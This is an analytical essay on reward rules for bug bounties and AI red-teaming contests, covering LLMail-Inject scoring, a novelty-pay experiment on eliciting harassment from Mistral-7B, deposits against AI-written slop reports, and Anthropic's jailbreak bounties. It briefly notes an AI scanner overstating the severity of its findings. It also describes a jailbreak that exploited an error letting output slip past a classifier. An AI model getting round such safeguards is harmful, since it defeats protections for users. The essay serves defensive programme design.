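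### Bonuses for early and rare solutions

LLMail-Inject used a similar discount for a different purpose. The first phase had 40 levels, each combining a model, a defence and an email scenario. A team's score for a level was

max(0.75, 0.95ᵏ) × 0.85ˢ

where k is the number of teams that solved the level earlier and s is the total number that solved it. The first part rewards speed. The first team to solve a level got the full amount, the second got 95% of it, and the seventh and all later teams got 75%. The second part rewards difficulty, because each new solution reduced every team's score for that level by 15%.

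The incentive to try unsolved levels was strong. In one scoreboard snapshot, one level had 23 solutions and another had none. The first team to solve the unsolved level would have earned 0.85 points, 56 times the roughly 0.015 points for the next team to solve the popular one. But only the top few teams won money, so the bonuses mattered financially only to teams with a chance of finishing near the top.

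Microsoft reports that the winner, who competed alone, solved 36 levels and was often among the first to solve them. The next three teams solved 36, 35 and 35. The bonuses may have encouraged teams to try many levels quickly, but these results don't show that they did, because there was no comparison group without bonuses and solving more levels would have raised a team's score anyway.

The bonuses did not specifically reward new methods. Winning teams noticed that attacks which beat the strongest defence also worked on other levels, so one attack could earn several bonuses. Teams that eventually beat one of the defences made an average of 157 attempts before their first success in the first email scenario, compared with 46 to 55 in the other three. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this as a sign that teams carried over what they had learned.

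In the second phase, the blocklist made many old attacks useless, and the share of submissions that succeeded fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. The organisers had also strengthened the defences, so the blocklist may not have caused much of the drop. A bonus can direct people towards a hard target, but nobody won the large one offered for breaking the GPT model with all the defences active at once.

### Two experiments on paying for novelty

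In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) compared people paid only for harmful results with people also paid for novelty. They used Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to recruit 521 people for an experiment in April 2025 and 554 for another in July. The paper is an unfinished draft that elsewhere mentions only "over 200" participants, so it is unclear how many people completed the experiments or were included in the analysis.

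Participants lived in the United States and had agreed to take part in studies that might contain upsetting material. After passing a test on the instructions, each had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open-weight model, and tried to make it produce harassing messages. They received no suggestions about how to do this. An automated judge from OpenAI scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harassment.

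A second program scored each reply's novelty by how much it differed from the most similar earlier reply in the same group. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group, which saw only the harassment scores, or a treatment group, which saw both scores. Everyone also received a fixed payment.

| Group | Bonus formula | Bonus for harassment 0.6 and novelty 0.3, if the maximum for harassment alone is £1 |
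|---|---|---|
| Control, both experiments | bonus rate × harassment | £0.60 |
| Treatment, experiment 1 | bonus rate × harassment × novelty, with novelty from 0 to 1 | £0.18 |
| Treatment, experiment 2 | bonus rate × harassment × novelty, with novelty from 1 to 2 | £0.78 |

The last figure assumes that the researchers rescaled novelty by adding 1. For the same reply, the treatment group could never earn more than the control group in experiment 1, and could never earn less in experiment 2. If novelty pay had the same effect in both experiments, low pay could not explain it.

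The control group's bonus was like a fixed price. The treatment group was in a contest, because participants earned less if someone had already produced a similar reply. This scheme resembled a gradual version of the first-finder rule.

Rehse and colleagues' main measure was harassment multiplied by novelty, taken from the best reply in each chat and averaged for each person. They expected the treatment group to score higher, but the control group did in both experiments (p = 0.025 and 0.037). These p-values come from one-sided tests in the direction opposite to their prediction. Two-sided tests would give roughly 0.05 and 0.07, so the evidence that novelty pay lowered scores is only suggestive. The draft doesn't give the size of the difference.

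The treatment group was significantly less successful at producing harassment. Its best replies were slightly more novel, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Across all replies, not just the best from each chat, the treatment group in experiment 2 scored higher for novelty, but the control group still produced more harassment and had a better combined score. The groups sent similar numbers of messages, so there is no sign that the treatment group tried less. The researchers think that participants found it difficult to pursue both goals at once.

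Novelty pay looked better when Rehse and colleagues excluded replies below a minimum harassment score. At every threshold they tried, in both experiments, the treatment group's remaining replies were significantly more novel. At some thresholds, its combined score was also higher. However, this comparison leaves out the replies that failed, and the groups may have differed in how many participants cleared the threshold or how skilled those participants were. The results justify testing a scheme that pays for novelty only when a reply is harmful enough, but such a scheme might not produce the same results.

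The researchers also compared the combined score with the bonuses paid. The treatment group scored higher per pound in experiment 1 and lower in experiment 2. The pay formulas largely explain this, and both results would occur even if the two groups produced identical replies. The reply in the table has the same value to the sponsor whichever group it comes from, but in experiment 1 it costs £0.18 from the treatment group and £0.60 from the control group. In experiment 2, it costs more from the treatment group.

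Paying for novelty changed what people tried. The treatment group's messages to the model were slightly more varied overall and differed noticeably in subject from the control group's, but the model's replies were not consistently more varied. Rehse and colleagues suggest that participants had similar ideas about what would count as novel. If so, the bonus may have moved some of them to the same new topics instead of spreading them out. Participants could see from the score whether a reply was unusual, but not which areas others had yet to explore.

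This test measured novelty in general, not the duplicate rate in a jailbreak bounty. If earlier replies had all been about politics, an insulting reply about sport would have earned a high novelty score, even if the participant had used the same trick to get it. The participants were members of the public attacking a small, old model, and many of the replies they got scored close to zero for harassment. Experienced testers may find it easier to be novel and successful at once. A sponsor who wants to use a novelty score should first try it on a small group and count how many distinct flaws the group finds.

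### Removing the common flaws first

A sponsor can also prevent duplicates by finding the obvious flaws before the contest begins. According to Code4rena's *Historical info*, the first hour of each audit used to be a "bot race" between automated tools. Code4rena paid for the best automated reports, shared the winning one with everyone within 24 hours of the start, and did not pay people for issues the best tools had found. It said this was better than "awarding 100 people for identifying the same issue". It has since dropped bot reports from its contests.

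In the ten-flaw example, suppose automated attacks find the two most common flaws in advance. If the sponsor excludes those flaws, 80 of the 100 submissions no longer qualify. The other 20 cover eight flaws, so 12 are duplicates instead of 90. Even under proportional shares, each submission would then earn $500, which is enough to justify a $200 search with a 40% chance of success.

Some of the 80 people would look for other flaws, and they might all choose the next most obvious approach. The sponsor would also have to pay for the automated search and describe the excluded flaws clearly enough for testers to avoid them. Still, testers would know about the exclusion before spending time on a duplicate, whereas under a discount or a first-finder rule they often learn of the overlap only after doing the work.

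## Which rules keep out low-quality submissions?

Unlike duplicates, many submissions don't point to a real flaw, and language models have made these much easier to write. Deposits, limits on tries and penalties for inaccuracy all give people something to lose by sending a bad submission, but hardly anyone has measured how well these rules work. The best before-and-after figures come from the software project curl, which stopped paying for reports, and they are hard to interpret because AI tools were improving at the same time.

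### Why a bad report can be a good bet

Suppose someone can have a language model write a vulnerability report for $1, and the report has a 1% chance of earning $500. The submitter gains $4 on average. If an engineer earning $60 an hour needs half an hour to check the report, the sponsor spends $30. On average, a hundred such reports gain the submitter about $400, while the sponsor spends $3,000 on triage and $500 on the reward to learn of one flaw. If the flaw is worth $2,000 to the sponsor, the sponsor loses $1,500.

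Now suppose the author must put down a $20 deposit, which the sponsor keeps if it rejects the report. The expected gain becomes

0.01 × $500 − 0.99 × $20 − $1 = −$15.80

More generally, if B is the reward, D the deposit and c the cost of writing the report, submitting is worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is at least

(c + D)/(B + D)

With the $20 deposit, that is about 4%, compared with 0.2% without one. The same deposit has much less effect when the reward is large:

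| Reward | Break-even chance, no deposit | $20 deposit | $100 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| $5,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| $35,000 | 0.003% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

For a $35,000 jailbreak bounty, a sponsor would need a deposit of about $1,460 to deter everyone with less than a 4% chance of winning. Few independent testers would risk that much.

A deposit can also be too high. In the example, the sponsor gains $1,500 from a real flaw after paying the reward, so a report is worth reading if it has at least a 2% chance of being right. A deposit of about $9 would deter reports with a lower chance. The $20 deposit also deters reports with a 2–4% chance, which the sponsor would be better off receiving.

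Triage is cheaper for jailbreaks because an automated judge can reject most failures for very little. But submitters still have a reason to gamble, because judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of worthless submissions, sending a hundred of them for $100 earns $500 on average.

### What AI-written reports did to bug bounties

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. From 2019 it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to its creator, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%, so the team had to read more than 20 reports to find a real one. Stenberg blamed AI-written "slop", but also people who twisted minor findings into critical ones. curl stopped paying at the end of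 January 2026.

Reports fell sharply in February, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and Stenberg couldn't tell which change was responsible. On March 1 the project went back to HackerOne, still without paying. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the confirmed rate had recovered to 15–16% and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Those figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities per month.

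Quality stayed high after curl returned to HackerOne, so the change of platform probably didn't cause the improvement. Ending payments may have, but there are two reasons to doubt that money explains everything. First, Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports, and HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful rise in their volume while curl's was rising sharply. Second, people from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg, in what he called an unscientific poll, that they were seeing the same trend as curl. Better AI tools could have raised the quality of reports at all projects, whether or not they paid.

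Ending payments kept the number of reports down only briefly. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called this break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. From October 26, curl asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that others could help assess them.

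Other organisations made similar changes:

- Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, said that its submissions had more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April, citing a "massive increase of low-quality reports".
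- The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had awarded more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software, paused new submissions. HackerOne's explanation, in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, was that discovery had outgrown the capacity to fix flaws. That is a different complaint from slop, since accurate reports also need engineers.
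- The committee that awards grants for the cryptocurrency Zcash closed its bounty because of duplicate, speculative and "low-signal" reports. The Zcash Community Grants Committee (2026), in *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program*, said it could no longer fund a "disclosure lottery". It still accepts reports, and now puts money into AI-assisted audits of its own.

GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code, kept its bounty but split it in two. For reports made from July 27, 2026, the public programme pays a fixed amount for each level of severity, while an invitation-only programme pays three to four times as much:

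| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A critical finding used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more in GitHub's public programme, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Lower pay alone won't stop speculative reports, because even a 0.1% chance of $10,000 is worth $10, far more than a machine-written report costs.

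The entry requirement for the better-paid programme gives people a stronger reason to be careful. GitHub (2026) requires one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings, and summarises the aim as "You earn more by submitting better." The low-severity option fits that aim less well, since a tester can qualify with seven minor flaws that would earn only $1,750 in total. GitHub gave no figures for how many reports it receives or what share are valid, so outsiders have no baseline for judging the new rules.

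### Deposits in practice

Several platforms for finding bugs in blockchain software already require deposits, partly because their users have digital wallets and can pay small sums across borders.

| Organisation | What the tester puts down | When the tester loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Code4rena | $25 in a digital currency for each report | The report is invalid or spam |
| Cantina | A minimum account balance set by each bounty, such as $100 | The report is low-effort, AI-generated or deliberately exaggerated, or the tester repeatedly abuses the system |
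| Ethereum Foundation | A small payment that the sender destroys | Always |

Code4rena's *Bounties* describes the rule closest to the one in the example. Code4rena returns the deposit if the sponsor accepts that a flaw is real but decides not to fix it. With a $500 reward, the $25 deposit would raise the break-even chance to about 5%. But Code4rena accepted only high and critical flaws, which often earn much more, so the deposit would have deterred only submissions with a very low chance of earning a reward.

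Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* protects testers who make honest mistakes, because they lose their deposit only when Cantina judges a report to be low-effort. That also weakens the deterrent. If Cantina identifies one in five speculative reports as low-effort, a $100 deposit costs testers the same on average as a $20 deposit that they lose on every rejection.

A small deposit barely reduces what honest testers with strong findings can expect to earn. Suppose Ana has found a real flaw worth $500, and the sponsor wrongly rejects 10% of valid reports. She expects $450 without a deposit and $448 with a $20 one. The larger problem is that she may not have the money to spare or may not be able to send it. Stenberg gave similar reasons for not charging curl's reporters. He expected international payments and refunds to create work, and thought a charge would keep out some people with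 legitimate findings.

Deposits also give a sponsor a reason to reject reports. For a genuine programme the extra temptation is small, since wrongly rejecting a $500 report already saves $500, and keeping a $20 deposit raises that to $520. A dishonest sponsor could gain much more. Bram Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, supports a deposit of about $100 but warns that scammers could open bounties for fake projects full of security holes and keep the money. At $100 each, a thousand reports would bring in $100,000.

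One of Cohen's readers suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has testers destroy the payment, so it gains nothing from rejecting a report, but testers with valid reports lose the payment too. Code4rena let testers appeal to other judges, which helps only if everybody knows who has the final say. In the discussion of Zcash's closure, a tester complained that maintainers had accepted several of his reports but nobody could tell him who would decide on payment, and a deposit would have given him another decision to dispute.

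None of the three organisations has published a comparison of reports from before and after it introduced its charge. Sherlock likewise advertises that "submission stakes discourage spam" but gives no figures. The arithmetic supports the claim for small rewards, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Getting testers to check their own work

A tester with a hundred possible findings can check them before submitting any. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models this choice. Testers check less than the organisation would like, because checking takes time they could spend searching and it is the organisation that has to read the invalid reports.

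Suppose ten of Ben's hundred findings are real. Checking one costs him $10 of time, and his checks catch 90% of the false ones without discarding any real ones. If he checks everything, he spends $1,000 and withholds 81 false reports, which saves the sponsor $2,430 in triage. But his rewards are the same whether or not he checks, so he submits all hundred unchecked.

One remedy is to require a minimum accuracy. According to another of Cohen's readers, Sherlock paid only people who had at least two valid bugs and whose reports were more than 20% valid. If Ben needs about 20%, he can submit his ten real findings with nearly 40 false ones, so he checks about 60 findings and stops. Somebody whose findings are already 50% accurate has no reason to check any. The rule also has a sharp cutoff, since a person with two valid and seven invalid reports qualifies, but one more invalid report would leave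 them with no payment.

Laszka and colleagues compare existing approaches of this kind and propose one that would let each person check as much as is worthwhile for them. Charging for every invalid report can have a similar effect. If the charge is $30, equal to the sponsor's triage cost, checking a finding saves Ben $24.30 on average, so he checks every one. It saves the person with 50% accuracy $13.50, also more than the $10 that checking costs. Someone with 70% accuracy would save only $8.10 and should submit without checking, which is also cheaper overall.

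DARPA, the research agency of the US military, used a gentler penalty in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. Teams built systems that found and repaired software flaws without human help. The final's scoring rules multiplied the points a system earned on a challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r was the share of its submissions that were accurate. For a system with ten accurate submissions, the multiplier works out as follows:

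| Inaccurate submissions | Accuracy | Share of points kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 94% |
| 30 | 25% | 68% |
| 90 | 10% | 34% |

The first few mistakes carry almost no penalty. If all accurate submissions earn equal points, a system with ten accurate submissions and no mistakes should submit any guess that has at least a 0.07% chance of being right. After ten mistakes, the minimum rises to about 11%. The rising penalty tolerates some error but stops a system from flooding the judges.

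In an open bounty, such a penalty would not affect the people who submit most of the low-quality reports. A newcomer with no accepted findings has no points to lose, so they can keep guessing without penalty until a guess succeeds. A deposit applies from the first report. This mattered less in DARPA's contest, which had a small field of selected teams. DARPA did not run a version without the penalty, so its results don't show how much difference the penalty made.

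### Asking for more evidence

Sponsors can also demand proof. The Ethereum Foundation requires a working demonstration of the flaw on a simulated network. It discards reports without proof and rejects demonstrations that depend on impossible conditions. The foundation also publishes a checklist for AI agents that includes reproducing a flaw before confirming it. When the foundation used AI agents to look for flaws in its own network, most of their findings were false, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* (2026).

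Requiring a demonstration filters out fewer low-quality submissions than it used to. Producing one was once complicated for reporters, but Stenberg, in *"ignore the slop"*, thinks it now takes "just a prompt or two". This helps sponsors when the demonstration works, but when it fails they may have to read both a long report and its code. A sponsor can avoid this by running demonstrations automatically and sending only the successful ones to an engineer.

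A single bad response from a language model may be a fluke. In August 2024, the AI Village, a group that organises events at DEF CON, ran a bounty there on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people tested it. The bounty had a tier for statistical evidence, in which testers had to show a pattern of failures across many prompts.

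Suppose a developer claims that its model fails on no more than 5% of a certain type of request. A tester sends 100 such requests and gets 12 failures. If the claim were true, 12 or more failures would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the evidence against the claim is strong.

Automation also weakens this kind of evidence. Someone who uses a program to test 200 types of request has about a 58% chance of getting at least one such result by luck, even if the developer's statement is true for all of them. A sponsor can guard against this by writing new requests of the same type and repeating the test, using the tester's data only to decide which type to retest.

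Requiring a large sample also burdens honest testers. It works for flaws that appear often, but documenting a rare and dangerous response might take thousands of attempts. A sponsor that wants reports of such responses needs a separate way to accept them.

### Choosing who can submit

Reputation rules screen testers by their past record rather than requiring a deposit for each report. HackerOne calculates a score called Signal from the quality of a person's earlier submissions. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, began requiring a Signal of at least 1.0 after receiving more than 30 reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026. At first, newcomers could still submit a limited number of reports. On February 19, Node.js stopped accepting their reports through HackerOne and told them to contact the security team through a chat group instead, according to its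 *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

The first version lasted only weeks, which suggests that a trial allowance was not enough for a small team, although Node.js did not explain the change. GitHub still gives people below its threshold up to four initial submissions. A newcomer whose reports each have a 50% chance of being valid has a 94% chance of at least one valid report in four tries, compared with 4% for someone whose reports each have a 1% chance. The limit distinguishes between them well, as long as a person can't get four more tries by opening another account.

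This cap also encourages people to rank their own findings. If Ben can submit only four, he would choose the ones he trusts most and might check them first. Unlike a deposit, the cap costs him no money. But a permanent cap would suit red-teaming poorly, because one skilled tester may find more distinct flaws than fifty others. GitHub's version avoids this problem by lifting the limit for people with a good record.

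Some sponsors choose their testers before any work begins. In the first bounty on Anthropic's safeguards, run through HackerOne, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers. Of these, 183 actively took part, and the researchers' best estimate is that they worked 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each. Because access was restricted, nobody could flood the programme with reports from new accounts, and invitees had a reputation to protect.

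Selection didn't guarantee that submissions would meet the sponsor's definition of success. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the tester had benefited from an error in the software around the safeguards, which let through up to 128 tokens (fragments of text) after a classifier had flagged the response. The report revealed little about the classifiers being tested, but an attacker could have used the same error. A sponsor that defines quality too narrowly will reject reports like this.

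The case for inviting only selected testers is based more on judgement than on measurement. Anthropic did not run an open programme alongside its invited one, and a sponsor never learns what the people it left out would have found. A smaller field can also increase each tester's chance of a reward, so it may be hard to tell whether better submissions come from better testers or stronger incentives.

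### Paying for quality

Anthropic changed several rules at once for later versions of its bounty, in which testers had to get a model to answer eight dangerous questions. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the company raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and tried to discourage weak jailbreaks by paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered only a few questions. It also applied a 1.05 multiplier for each "strong pass", an additional answer with at least 75% of the detail that an unprotected model would give. If the multipliers compound, five strong passes turn a $10,000 reward into about $12,760.

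This scheme gives a tester with a narrow attack a reason to keep working on it before submitting. Rehse and colleagues' experiments on paying for novelty are a reason for some caution about rewarding two qualities at once. But a stronger jailbreak often improves both breadth and detail, so these may be easier to pursue together than harm and novelty.

Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones with their grading rubrics so they could practise on material that no longer counted. The researchers found that this improved the quality of submissions, but they give no figures. Publishing the rubrics for the current questions could have encouraged testers to tailor their answers to them, particularly where a program compares answers with a list of expected points.

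The programme's results don't show which of the changes helped. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to an older set of safeguards, and five in 569,000 queries to a newer one under the revised rules. The safeguards had changed along with the incentives, so the rate may have fallen just because the newer system was harder to break. A better test would give the rubrics to a randomly chosen half of the testers and compare the two groups' submissions.

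Free access to a model can attract people who have no interest in testing it. Anthropic switched from credits to credit-free access partly to prevent such misuse. When counting queries, it also excluded people if its safeguards refused 5% or less of their requests, because they might have been using the programme for something else. Sponsors that pay per attempt would need a similar filter.

### Should automation be allowed?

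Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) write in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that rules on AI tools depend partly on a competition's purpose. In a Capture the Flag competition, players solve security puzzles to retrieve hidden text. The organisers of one university competition told the researchers that no AI policy was necessary, and an agent the researchers built then solved 20 of the competition's challenges in under ten minutes. Such a result defeats the purpose of a competition meant to train students or identify talent, but not of one meant to find the fastest solution.

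The researchers suggest creating separate divisions for different levels of AI use and recording players' activity to help investigate suspicious results. They interviewed only three people and consider the methods for interpreting such records immature, so their proposals are preliminary.

A sponsor that wants to find flaws has less reason to care who or what found them. Current rules vary accordingly. Gray Swan requires a person to drive each agent, which limits volume and keeps some human effort in every entry. Cantina can keep the deposit of anyone whose report is clearly machine-written, whereas the Ethereum Foundation gives AI agents instructions. Cantina's rule is the hardest to defend on grounds of quality. Stenberg wrote in late 2026 that slop had practically disappeared since the spring, even though all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to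 some extent.

Accurate machine-written reports can still overload a team. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for flaws, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards. Almost all the reports were useful, but the scanner had overstated their importance, and someone had to review each one. A weekly limit on reports from each source would address this overload more directly than a ban on AI.

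A ban could also keep the most serious flaws from being reported. The same scanner found one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, which a malicious server could in principle have used to run its own code on a victim's machine. No one in Anthropic's bounty found a universal jailbreak for its two-stage safeguards, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.
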